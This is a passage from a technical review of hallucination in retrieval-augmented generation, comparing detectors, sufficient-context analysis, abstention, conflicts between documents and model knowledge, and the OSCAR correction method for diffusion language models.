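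Token probability scored 47% AUROC and 5% average precision on the same test. With the same smoothing as CORTEX, RAGLens, an earlier detector that also reads internal states, had an AUROC within a point of CORTEX's, but CORTEX's average precision was 2 to 9 points higher.

CORTEX reached an AUROC of 82% to 84% on a second dataset, HalluRAG, in which GPT-4o had labelled whole sentences. Furumai and colleagues trained a new classifier for each dataset, so CORTEX's performance in an unfamiliar domain is unknown. Because CORTEX runs a separate model over the text, it can check answers from closed models. However, it detects missing support rather than falsehood, and in one case it flagged reasonable advice that wasn't in the documents.

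### How the labels change the scores

To score a detector, researchers must first establish which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and counted an answer as wrong if it overlapped too little with the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared ROUGE-L and a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human judgement on 200 answers, deliberately including many on which the two methods disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge marked as wrong.

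They then re-scored several detectors using the judge's labels. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent on Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, and EigenScore compares internal states across sampled answers, much as SeaKR does.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, judge |
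|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.5 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 57.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.1 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 71.2 |
| EigenScore | 76.3 | 68.6 | 81.7 | 65.6 |

EigenScore ranked first under ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy ranked first under the judge. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, which fell from 85.2% to 58.4%. This is a 31% drop relative to the original score. Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide the drop by the lower score.

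Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L marked answers of more than 100 tokens as wrong whether or not they were, so any detector that responded to length scored well. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers reached an AUROC of 72% for Llama and 71% for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 77% and 73%. Older detection scores based on word overlap are therefore a poor guide to how well a trigger would work.

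A language-model judge also needs the right instructions, as GPT-5.4's many false alarms in the test by Valjakka and colleagues showed, but instructions matter more for some judges than for others. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human labels at a kappa of at least 0.69 whether the prompt asked if the reference supported an answer or if the answer was factually correct. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller judge, agreed with the human labels less under the factual-correctness prompt than under the reference-support prompt on two of the three sets of answers.

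## Does the model use retrieved evidence correctly?

When a RAG system gives the wrong year for Marta Ilves's death, either her biography never reached the prompt, or it did and the model still got the year wrong. Supporters of retrieval tend to blame the remaining errors on poor search, while supporters of decoding-time correction blame the model for misreading the retrieved text, a problem that a better retriever cannot fix.

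In two studies, models answered more accurately when they were given the evidence than when they depended on retrieval. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test for research agents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the relevant documents, but only 14.6% when it had to find them with BM25. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) used questions that need two to four facts from separate articles, and the retrievers often found only some of these facts. Models scored 26 to 34 points lower with retrieved passages than with a long text that included the evidence.

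*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) split medical questions into separate points. Models overrode the retrieved evidence with parametric knowledge on 28.4% of these points, while the evidence itself was at fault on only 7.0%. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced errors without a new search by strengthening the influence of relevant evidence inside the model.

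Whether errors arise during retrieval or afterwards depends partly on how hard the search is. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a model with 9 billion parameters check 293 claims, at first against small collections built from the annotated evidence. A single search put the complete evidence into the prompt for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still wrongly reported "not enough information" for 34 claims, 33 of which had the complete evidence in the prompt. The model declined to decide on 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but the system's validation rules overturned it.

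In one such case, the model correctly rejected a claim about Labor Day in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no supporting passage was found. When the same system searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or full archived web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

### Sufficient context

Researchers can separate the two causes only if they know whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. A page naming Ilves as the composer is insufficient for the opera question, but that page plus her biography is sufficient.

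A retrieved passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient, whereas one that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

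The definition does not require a reference answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. It also does not require the context to be true, so a biography that misprints the year as 1931 still counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater. Given one worked example, its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text.

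The rater rated the context sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions with hand-picked web pages, and for about 44% of those in HotpotQA, where the system retrieved five passages. MuSiQue supplies 20 passages with each question, yet 55.4% of the sampled questions lacked sufficient context. Errors on these datasets therefore cannot all be counted as the model misreading its context.

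The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with sufficient and insufficient context. All four models date from May to August 2024 and are well behind current ones.

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
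| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what each side's remedy could achieve. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on MuSiQue was

0.446 · 83.4 + 0.554 · 61.4 = 71.2%

GPT-4o would have gained 12 points if better search had made every context sufficient and its accuracy on sufficient contexts had stayed at 83.4%. It would have gained 7 points if it had instead read every sufficient context perfectly. Gemma would have gained more from perfect reading (34 points) than from perfect search (7 points). On HotpotQA, GPT-4o would also have gained more from reading (12 points) than from search (7 points). Some of those apparent reading errors occur only because the reference answer contradicts the document.

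The three larger models answered correctly surprisingly often without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues give the range as 35% to 62%, though the rates in the table run from 33% to 61%. They think the main reason is parametric knowledge. GPT-4o could answer 48% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents. Models can also guess the answers to yes/no questions, or use an incomplete passage to fill a gap in what they know. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, which depended more on the context, the same three models answered 10% to 23% correctly when the context was insufficient.

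Documents also made the models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10% of questions without documents and to 66% of those with insufficient context. That comparison probably overstates the harm, because the questions with insufficient context may be harder than the full set.

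More recent models show a similar split. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested questions about long visual documents. When the top three retrieved pages included every page needed, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 2 to 4 points lower than when given only the needed pages. When a needed page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points lower, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 points lower, even when the search had found every needed page. In most of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Extra pages can evidently interfere with reading. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise found that answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages.

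### Selective answering

A system could decline to answer whenever the context is insufficient. For GPT-4o on MuSiQue, this would have prevented at most 21 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 34 right ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer.

To measure confidence, they asked closed models for their two most likely answers and the probability of each. They had open models write 20 answers and judge each one several times. A cheaper rater, FLAMe, supplied the sufficiency label. Logistic regression then combined the two signals, in effect estimating the chance that the answer is right:

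P(right) = σ(b + w₁ · confidence + w₂ · sufficient)

Here "sufficient" is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it is not. Suppose b = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1.5, and the system answers only if the result is at least 0.6. With a confidence of 0.7, the result is 0.83 if the context is sufficient, so the system answers, and 0.52 if it is not, so the system declines. With a confidence of 0.95, the result is 0.70 even without sufficient context, so the system answers.

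Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it rated safest. The label did not improve accuracy for Gemma on MuSiQue, where most of the model's answers were wrong.

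Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on MuSiQue questions, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. It then declined 2% of questions, down from 12% before training. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) reports better results from training on matched versions of each question, with and without supporting evidence. Its models learned to decline when the search had failed, without a measurable loss of accuracy elsewhere, but they did not learn to judge partly relevant evidence.

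### Asking the model to decline

A simple instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims when the retrieved text obviously lacks part of the answer. In a small test, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave models three-part questions with short reference texts that covered only some of the parts. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the text, and to say when it did not cover a part, cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

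The remaining problem was exaggeration. One text said that "many job sites prohibit bots", which a model turned into "no". Mohammadi used a stronger model as judge and found such added claims in 17% to 19% of the covered parts, even with the instruction. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

Retrieved passages are usually harder to judge, because they are about the right topic even when they lack the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of questions when the evidence was insufficient, and refused up to 30% when it was sufficient. In *CLADE* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 84% of the time when a page did not mention the answer, but only 55% of the time when the page named the broader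 category the answer belonged to.

### Commercial products and missing answers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products in August 2026. All three authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 short factual questions, and asked every question three times.

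The document turned out not to contain the answer to 18 of the questions. This gave 54 trials per product in which a system that relies only on its documents should decline to answer. In these trials, do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer as a violation, even a correct one.

| Product and underlying model | Trials answered, of 54 | Correct answers among these | Accuracy over all questions | Questions declined |
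|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 53 | 33 | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 12 | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 9 | 6 | 86.6% | 11.1% |

Many of the violations were therefore true but unfaithful to the documents. Whether Gemini's policy was a mistake depends on the penalty for errors. Its 33 right and 20 wrong answers would score better than declining if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than 1.65 times the credit for a right one, but do Rosario and colleagues set it at four times the credit, which makes declining score better. On a company's private documents, parametric knowledge would probably supply far fewer right answers.

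The gap between Gemini and the other two products is large, but 18 questions are too few to separate OpenAI's product from CustomGPT.ai's. Only the OpenAI and Gemini products received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, which should have put CustomGPT.ai, the authors' own product, at a disadvantage. On the main score, OpenAI's product came first and CustomGPT.ai's came last. The authors have released the logs, so others can check the results.

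When the products did answer, 97% to 98% of their answers were correct. Nearly all the wrong answers that Gemini and CustomGPT.ai gave outside the 18 questions came with retrieved sources, so a citation was little protection against error.

### When documents contradict the model

Earlier studies differ on how often models follow a document that contradicts what they have learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites one from 2021 in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time, and one from 2024 in which they followed the document 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The older study swapped a name in an existing passage, while the newer one used fluent text written to support the false answer.

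*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive to models on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changing or disputed predicted persuasion better than its popularity did. This is a problem for retrieval because changing facts are among those for which a model most needs documents.

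Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested 15 systems, including recent commercial models. For each question they took a passage that supported the right answer and edited one statement so that it supported a specific false one. They then counted how often a model adopted the false answer, using only the questions it had answered correctly without documents:

misleading rate = false answers adopted / questions answered correctly without documents

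One of the two instructions tested told the model to prefer its own knowledge if the documents contradicted well-known facts. The other told it to treat the documents as the primary source even if they seemed mistaken. The table gives misleading rates in per cent for six of the systems, averaged over three positions of the false answer in the passage.

| Model | TriviaQA, prefer own knowledge | TriviaQA, trust documents | HotpotQA, prefer own knowledge | HotpotQA, trust documents |
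|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3 | 20.3 | 10.9 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 12.2 | 21.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.5 | 22.3 | 11.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0 | 38.3 | 28.3 | 46.3 |
| Search-R1 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 52.9 |

The larger commercial models resisted false passages much better than the small open ones. Search-R1 and the three other systems trained to search were the most easily misled, although here they received fixed passages and could not search for others. Each model was tested on its own set of questions, so small differences between models mean little.

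Telling models to trust the documents brought no clear benefit. On TriviaQA, it changed average accuracy with unedited passages by at most half a point in each group of models. In a separate test of 500 questions, it raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B adopted false answers by 14 and 10 points, and it did not measurably help them correct their own mistakes when the passage was right. Given a correct passage, they fixed 70% to 73% of those mistakes with either instruction, so ignoring documents altogether would leave many mistakes uncorrected.

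RAG-Stress measures what happens when a false passage is in the prompt, not how often real searches return one. Human checkers also found problems with about 12% of the edits in a sample.

A system can sometimes notice a false document because another document contradicts it. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, have a small model estimate how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer, leaving the rest of its weight unassigned. Suppose one passage gives 0.8 to 1937 and leaves 0.2 unassigned, while another gives 0.7 to 1931 and leaves 0.3. Combining them gives

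support for 1937: 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24

support for 1931: 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.14

conflict: 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56

unassigned by both: 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06

The classical rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which leaves an uncertainty of only 0.06/0.44 = 0.14. Hossain and colleagues can instead add all of the conflict (0.56) to the uncertainty, raising it to 0.62. When uncertainty is high, their system explains the disagreement or declines to answer. On ambiguous questions from the CRAG benchmark, they estimate that 34.8% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 45.3% for the similarly named Corrective RAG.

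### What better search, better reading and declining can fix

Better search can fix errors caused by missing evidence if the collection contains that evidence. A sufficiency check can help by triggering another search instead of a refusal. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that works this way. Asked which of the two most-watched television finales was longer, it first identifies *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, then detects that the running times are missing and searches for them. Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard RAG. However, repeated searching did not recover the accuracy that Pavlíček and colleagues' system lost on the full collections, perhaps because their model was much smaller.

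Improving how the model reads retrieved evidence can fix errors where it had the evidence but took the wrong value from it or answered from memory instead. Context-aware decoding is meant to stop the model from answering from memory, and is safest when the developer trusts the document collection.

Declining to answer is the right response when the collection does not contain the answer and the model cannot supply it either. Declining replaces a wrong answer with no answer, but the system also withholds some right answers, and the threshold for declining determines how many.

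A plausible false document is harder to handle. A good retriever may rank it first, a faithful reader will repeat it, and a sufficiency check will pass it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that instructing small models to decline did not solve the problem when one passage contained a false answer and the others contained no answer. Detecting the error requires a second source or reliable parametric knowledge.

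## A direct comparison of the three remedies in one model

Most studies test one remedy at a time, using their own models, prompts and questions, so their gains are hard to compare. *OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested naive RAG, inference-time correction and targeted retrieval on the same model, LLaDA-8B. Correction raised the score about five times as much as naive RAG did. However, LLaDA-8B is an unusual kind of model, and the retrieval tested was probably weak.

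### How a diffusion language model writes

LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which does not write from left to right. It starts with a row of blank positions, or masks, and fills them in over many steps:

1. For every masked position, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the question and all the tokens filled in so far, on both sides of the position.
2. It fills in the positions where it is most confident.
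3. It leaves the others masked and starts again, until no masks remain.

Shah and colleagues used 128 steps for LLaDA-8B. They also tested correction on Dream-7B, a second diffusion model, with 64 steps.

A token normally stays fixed once the model has filled it in, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. In the opera example, the model might fill in the wrong year, "1931", while the composer's name is still blank, and then choose a name that fits that year.

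In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) think this inability to revise partly explains why diffusion models make more factual errors than comparable left-to-right models. On precise questions about Wikipedia, the base version of LLaDA-8B answered 3.9% correctly, compared with 10.3% for Llama-3-8B. Dream-7B answered 6.0% correctly, compared with 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The second pair is the closer match, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights.

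### From eight drafts to one corrected answer

OSCAR masks doubtful tokens again so that the model can refill them. It finds these tokens by assuming that a fact is doubtful if it changes with the order in which the model fills positions.

1. The model writes eight answers in parallel. Each run, or chain, fills in the positions in its own random order.
2. At each position, the system computes the entropy of the eight final tokens, using each token's share of the chains as its probability.

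3. The system flags the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and joins neighbouring ones into spans. It adds two tokens on each side of a span and drops spans of fewer than three tokens.
4. It takes the chain that agrees best with the others, masks the flagged spans in it, and has the model refill them over eight steps. All other tokens stay fixed.

Suppose six chains end with 1931 and two with 1937. The cross-chain entropy at that position is then

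H = −(0.75 · log 0.75 + 0.25 · log 0.25) = 0.56

The entropy of the eight chains' answers would be 0 if they all agreed and log 8 = 2.08 if they all differed. When the model refills the span, it can choose the year again with the composer's name already in place. It might write 1937, although a majority vote would have kept 1931.

Because the system compares tokens position by position, it can treat a difference in wording as uncertainty. If one chain begins "She died" and another "Marta Ilves died", every later token is in a different position, even when both chains give the same date.

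For targeted retrieval, the system searches Wikipedia with the text of the flagged span and gives the model the top passage during the refill. The span text is a cruder query than those FLARE and DRAGIN use. If only the year were in doubt, the query would be little more than "12 May 1931", which has the wrong year and lacks the composer's name.

### What each remedy added

The table gives Shah and colleagues' mean F1 for LLaDA-8B on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, in per cent.

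| Method | Mean F1 | Gain over unaided model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 51.7 | – |
| Naive RAG | 53.5 | 1.8 |
| Correction alone | 60.8 | 9.1 |
| Correction with naive RAG | 62.4 | 10.7 |
| Correction with targeted retrieval | 64.2 | 12.5 |

Correction alone accounts for 9.1 of the 12.5 points the full system gained. Naive retrieval added 1.8 points to the unaided model and 1.6 points to the model with correction, so the two gains barely overlap. Targeted retrieval added 3.4 points to correction, about twice as much as naive retrieval. The table has no row for targeted retrieval alone because OSCAR searches only for spans it is about to refill.

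The gains from correction alone were larger on single-fact questions than on multi-hop ones. Each dataset had 500 questions.

| Dataset | F1 | Exact match | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58.2 → 68.9 | 51.0 → 61.4 | 57 | 5 |
| HotpotQA | 45.2 → 52.7 | 37.0 → 43.6 | 34 | 1 |

The net gains are (57 − 5)/500 = 10.4 points and (34 − 1)/500 = 6.6 points, which equal the changes in exact match. Counts this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance. Dream-7B gained almost the same amounts, with F1 rising from 50.5% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 38.8% to 46.1% on HotpotQA.

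Chance is harder to rule out in the comparison of retrieval methods. The 1.8-point difference between naive and targeted retrieval is about 18 answers in 1,000, and the retrieval table has no error margins.

### Does the choice of spans matter?

Shah and colleagues tested whether refilling part of an answer helps regardless of where the gap is, and whether writing eight answers helps without any refilling. Their averages for these tests include CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set on which OSCAR changed nothing because the chains agreed on the one-token answers. The gains therefore look about a third smaller than on TriviaQA and HotpotQA alone.

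| Method | Mean F1 on three datasets |
|---|---|
| Unaided model | 62.9 |
| Refilling random spans | 62.8 |
| The chain that agrees best with the others | 62.9 |
| Majority vote at each position | 65.1 |
| OSCAR without retrieval | 69.0 |

Refilling random spans did not help, so the choice of spans matters. The majority vote gained 2.2 points without refilling anything, compared with OSCAR's 6.1. It is a fairly weak control because voting at each position can combine pieces of incompatible answers. A vote over whole answers would have been a better test of how much making eight attempts helps.

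The order of refilling had a surprisingly large effect, given that it affects only the flagged spans. OSCAR fills in the most confident tokens at the first step and uses a random order for the other seven steps. When the model kept its usual order throughout, the average fell to 61.8%, below that of the unaided model. A fully random order gave 64.6%.

Shah and colleagues also varied the number of chains, the flagging threshold and the span length. They report these comparisons on the same averages as their main results and do not mention a separate set of questions for choosing the settings. If they chose the best settings on the test questions, the reported gain from correction is somewhat too high. They describe no similar tuning for naive RAG.

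### Errors on which all the chains agree

Like semantic entropy, cross-chain entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. Shah and colleagues found that these confident errors made up 15.5% of the errors on TriviaQA (38 of 245), 20.0% on HotpotQA (63 of 315) and 9.0% on RAGTruth (53 of 592).

The paper describes these as counts of token positions. But 245 and 315 are exactly the numbers of questions LLaDA-8B first got wrong, so the counts probably refer to whole answers. In that case, the chains disagreed somewhere in 207 of the wrong TriviaQA answers, and OSCAR fixed at most 57 of them, or 28%. On HotpotQA it fixed at most 34 of 252, or 13%. OSCAR therefore had a chance to detect most of the remaining errors but did not correct them.

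Shah and colleagues suggest retrieval for the confident errors, since the model seems to lack the facts. OSCAR's own targeted retrieval can't help with these errors, but using the question as the search query might. The retrieval table does not include a combination of the two.

### Unsupported spans in RAGTruth

On RAGTruth, Shah and colleagues report that OSCAR reduced unsupported text by 38% in answers to questions, 41% in summaries and 44% in descriptions of structured data. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy contained 67% of the unsupported ones, compared with 48% for TraceDet, a detector trained on labelled errors.

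It is unclear how Shah and colleagues measured this. They do not explain how they labelled LLaDA's new text, and RAGTruth's labels apply only to texts that other models wrote before LLaDA was released. Shah and colleagues also give two figures for the rise in a factual-precision score, 0.072 and 0.148, apparently for the same settings.

### How strong was the retrieval?

Shah and colleagues conclude that OSCAR's main gain comes from refilling rather than from retrieved evidence. Their results support this, but other groups have found much larger gains from plain retrieval with LLaDA. The table compares their result with those in *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (Kim and Ye, 2026) and *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It shows F1 in per cent, without and with retrieved passages.

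| Study | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 58.2 → not reported | 45.2 → not reported | 1.8 |
| Kim and Ye | 32.0 → 55.1 | 21.5 → 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Dai and colleagues | 42.9 → 85.9 | 22.6 → 39.4 | 29.9 |

The gain in the first row may be small because the model received too little text. Shah and colleagues describe only one retriever, which supplies one passage of 256 tokens, and they do not state whether naive RAG used the same setting. If it did, the model would usually have lacked part of the evidence on HotpotQA. Kim and Ye supplied three passages.

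The average may also hide opposite effects. In Kim and Ye's test, retrieval helped LLaDA-8B greatly on TriviaQA but harmed it on HotpotQA. Shah and colleagues do not report the two datasets separately, and a gain of 9 points on one and a loss of 5.4 on the other would also average to a gain of 1.8.

Their unaided model also started from a much higher score, which left fewer errors for retrieval to fix. The reason for the higher score is unclear, though Kim and Ye limited answers to 32 tokens and 32 steps.

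LLaDA also seems unusually sensitive to the test setup. Kim and Ye followed Dai and colleagues' prompts and decoding settings, yet the two studies' TriviaQA scores for LLaDA with retrieval differ by 31 points. For Dream, the scores differ by only 4 points, at 78.4% and 82.3%.

With Dream, however, retrieval produced larger gains than correction. Plain retrieval raised its F1 by 35 points on TriviaQA and 9 on HotpotQA in Kim and Ye's test, while OSCAR's correction raised it by 11 and 7 points in Shah and colleagues' test. The starting scores differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that correction generally beats retrieval. The OSCAR result better supports the claim that correction can add a good deal when retrieval is weak.

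### Better use of the retrieved passages

LLaDA's poor result on HotpotQA seems to be partly a problem of how it uses the passages. Kim and Ye developed a decoding method that decides, for each token and step, how far to trust them. Like context-aware decoding (CAD), it combines the logits with and without the passages:

score = logit without + λ · (logit with − logit without)

With λ = 0 the passages have no effect, and λ = 1 is plain RAG. CAD uses a fixed λ above 1. Kim and Ye instead compute

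λ = tanh(0.1 · signal / noise)

The signal measures how much the passages change the model's prediction. The noise is the entropy of the prediction with the passages, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If the signal is 6 and the entropy is 0.5, λ is tanh(1.2) = 0.83. With the same signal and an entropy of 2, λ falls to tanh(0.3) = 0.29.

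With this method, LLaDA-8B's F1 rose from 55.1% to 73.1% on TriviaQA and from 15.6% to 28.9% on HotpotQA. CAD with λ = 2 scored 23.9% and 9.0%. On Natural Questions, plain RAG corrected 13.5% of all answers and made 5.1% wrong that had been right, while the new method corrected 23.4% and made 2.2% wrong. The net gain from the same passages grew from 8.4 to 21.2 points.

Dream already used the passages well and gained only about one point of F1 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so the method seems mainly to repair a weakness of LLaDA. That weakness would also have lowered the naive RAG score in the OSCAR comparison.

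### Searching with an unfinished draft

A diffusion model has a rough guess at its whole answer from the first step. In *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models*, Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) present SARDI, a system that uses this guess to search for passages. At every step, SARDI adds the model's best guess for each masked position to the question, searches again, and replaces the previous passages with the seven best results. It makes a guess permanent when the guess's probability passes a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. If no guess passes, it makes the most probable one permanent.

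In the opera example, an early guess at the composer's name could lead the next search to her biography before the model had settled on a year.

FLARE removes low-confidence tokens from its query, but SARDI worked best when it kept them all. Jünger and colleagues argue that a wrong token does little harm in a query but can cause errors in everything generated after it when it appears in the answer.

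The researchers tested SARDI on a version of Dream-7B that they had trained to write out its reasoning, because the original almost never did so when given retrieved passages. Without written reasoning, the draft rarely contains the intermediate names needed for a search. The table gives exact-match scores as percentages.

| Dataset | One search with the question | SARDI |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.9 | 48.7 |
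| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.7 | 59.1 |
| MuSiQue | 11.1 | 20.6 |

Both columns use the same model and the same number of passages, so the gain comes from searching again with better queries. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy on questions that chain two facts together rose from 16.6% to 45.3%. On simple comparisons, where the question already names everything to search for, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.6%.

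These gains are as large as those from OSCAR's correction, and they do not depend on diffusion. Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model with the same extra training, scored 58.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA when the system searched again after every token. SARDI's main advantage there was speed. It took 0.56 seconds per question, compared with 1.26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Neither Jünger and colleagues nor Kim and Ye combined their retrieval with OSCAR's correction. Better evidence would probably prevent some of the errors that OSCAR fixes, so OSCAR's 9-point gain might shrink.

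### The cost of eight chains

Shah and colleagues report that OSCAR takes 1.3 times as long as ordinary decoding and uses 1.67 times as much memory. They kept the delay low by running the eight chains together on four powerful GPUs. The chains still require about eight times the computation, so a server with no spare capacity would slow down much more.

Finding the doubtful answers may not require eight chains. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use the entropy of each token at the step when the model fills it in. They give later steps more weight:

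TRE = Σ (t/T) · H(t)

Here T is the number of steps and H(t) is the total entropy of the tokens that the model fills in at step t. A token with an entropy of 1.2 adds 0.9 to the score at step 96 of 128, but only 0.3 at step 32.

This score, from a single run, had an average AUROC of 82.7% for LLaDA-8B on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA. Shah and colleagues report the same figure for cross-chain entropy, although the two groups may have labelled the answers differently. TRE rates a whole answer, so a corrector would still need a way to choose which spans to correct.

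The claim that OSCAR detects errors better than trained detectors also depends on how the answers are labelled. Its AUROC on LLaDA-8B was 86.5% when GPT-4o judged the answers, but 76.4% under exact match. DynHD, the best trained detector in the comparison, had 84.2%.

The two groups disagree about when errors become visible. Shah and colleagues found that the chains' disagreement over wrong facts peaked early, whereas Weng and colleagues saw little difference between right and wrong answers until the last steps. The order in which tokens are filled in may explain part of this, because a model that starts with the tokens it is most confident about leaves the doubtful ones until the end, while OSCAR's random orders fill in some of them earlier.

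### An outside test and some unexplained figures

No other group seems to have repeated the retrieval comparison. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used OSCAR as a baseline on 122 questions from TruthfulQA. OSCAR raised the share of truthful answers from 49.2% to 51.2% with LLaDA-8B and from 49.2% to 51.8% with Dream-7B, gains of two or three questions.

This is a weak test of OSCAR because all the chains may well agree on a common misconception. Zhang and colleagues also had the models write in blocks of four tokens, which leaves little room for the filling order to vary.

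Their version may differ from the original in other ways. It raised LLaDA-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by 15.6 points, but Shah and colleagues found no change on multiple-choice questions.

Some of the figures in the original paper are also inconsistent. Shah and colleagues report an overall gain from correction of 8.3 points of F1, but the per-dataset results for either model imply an average of about 6 points with CommonsenseQA and about 9 without it. The gains in the retrieval table do agree with the per-dataset results, so the discrepancy affects the overall figure more than the comparison of remedies.

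OSCAR masked 5% of tokens again when it flagged 5% of positions, and 40% when it flagged 40%. Adding two tokens on each side of every span should have made the masked share larger than the flagged share, unless the system also dropped many short spans. If it drops short spans before extending them, it would ignore a single doubtful token, such as the year in the opera example.

### Other models

Shah and colleagues describe LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B as the only large diffusion models publicly available in early 2026. Guo and Tan cite several others, including the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 and its successor, LLaDA2.1, which can edit tokens it has already filled in. If a model can already undo its early mistakes, OSCAR may have fewer left to fix.

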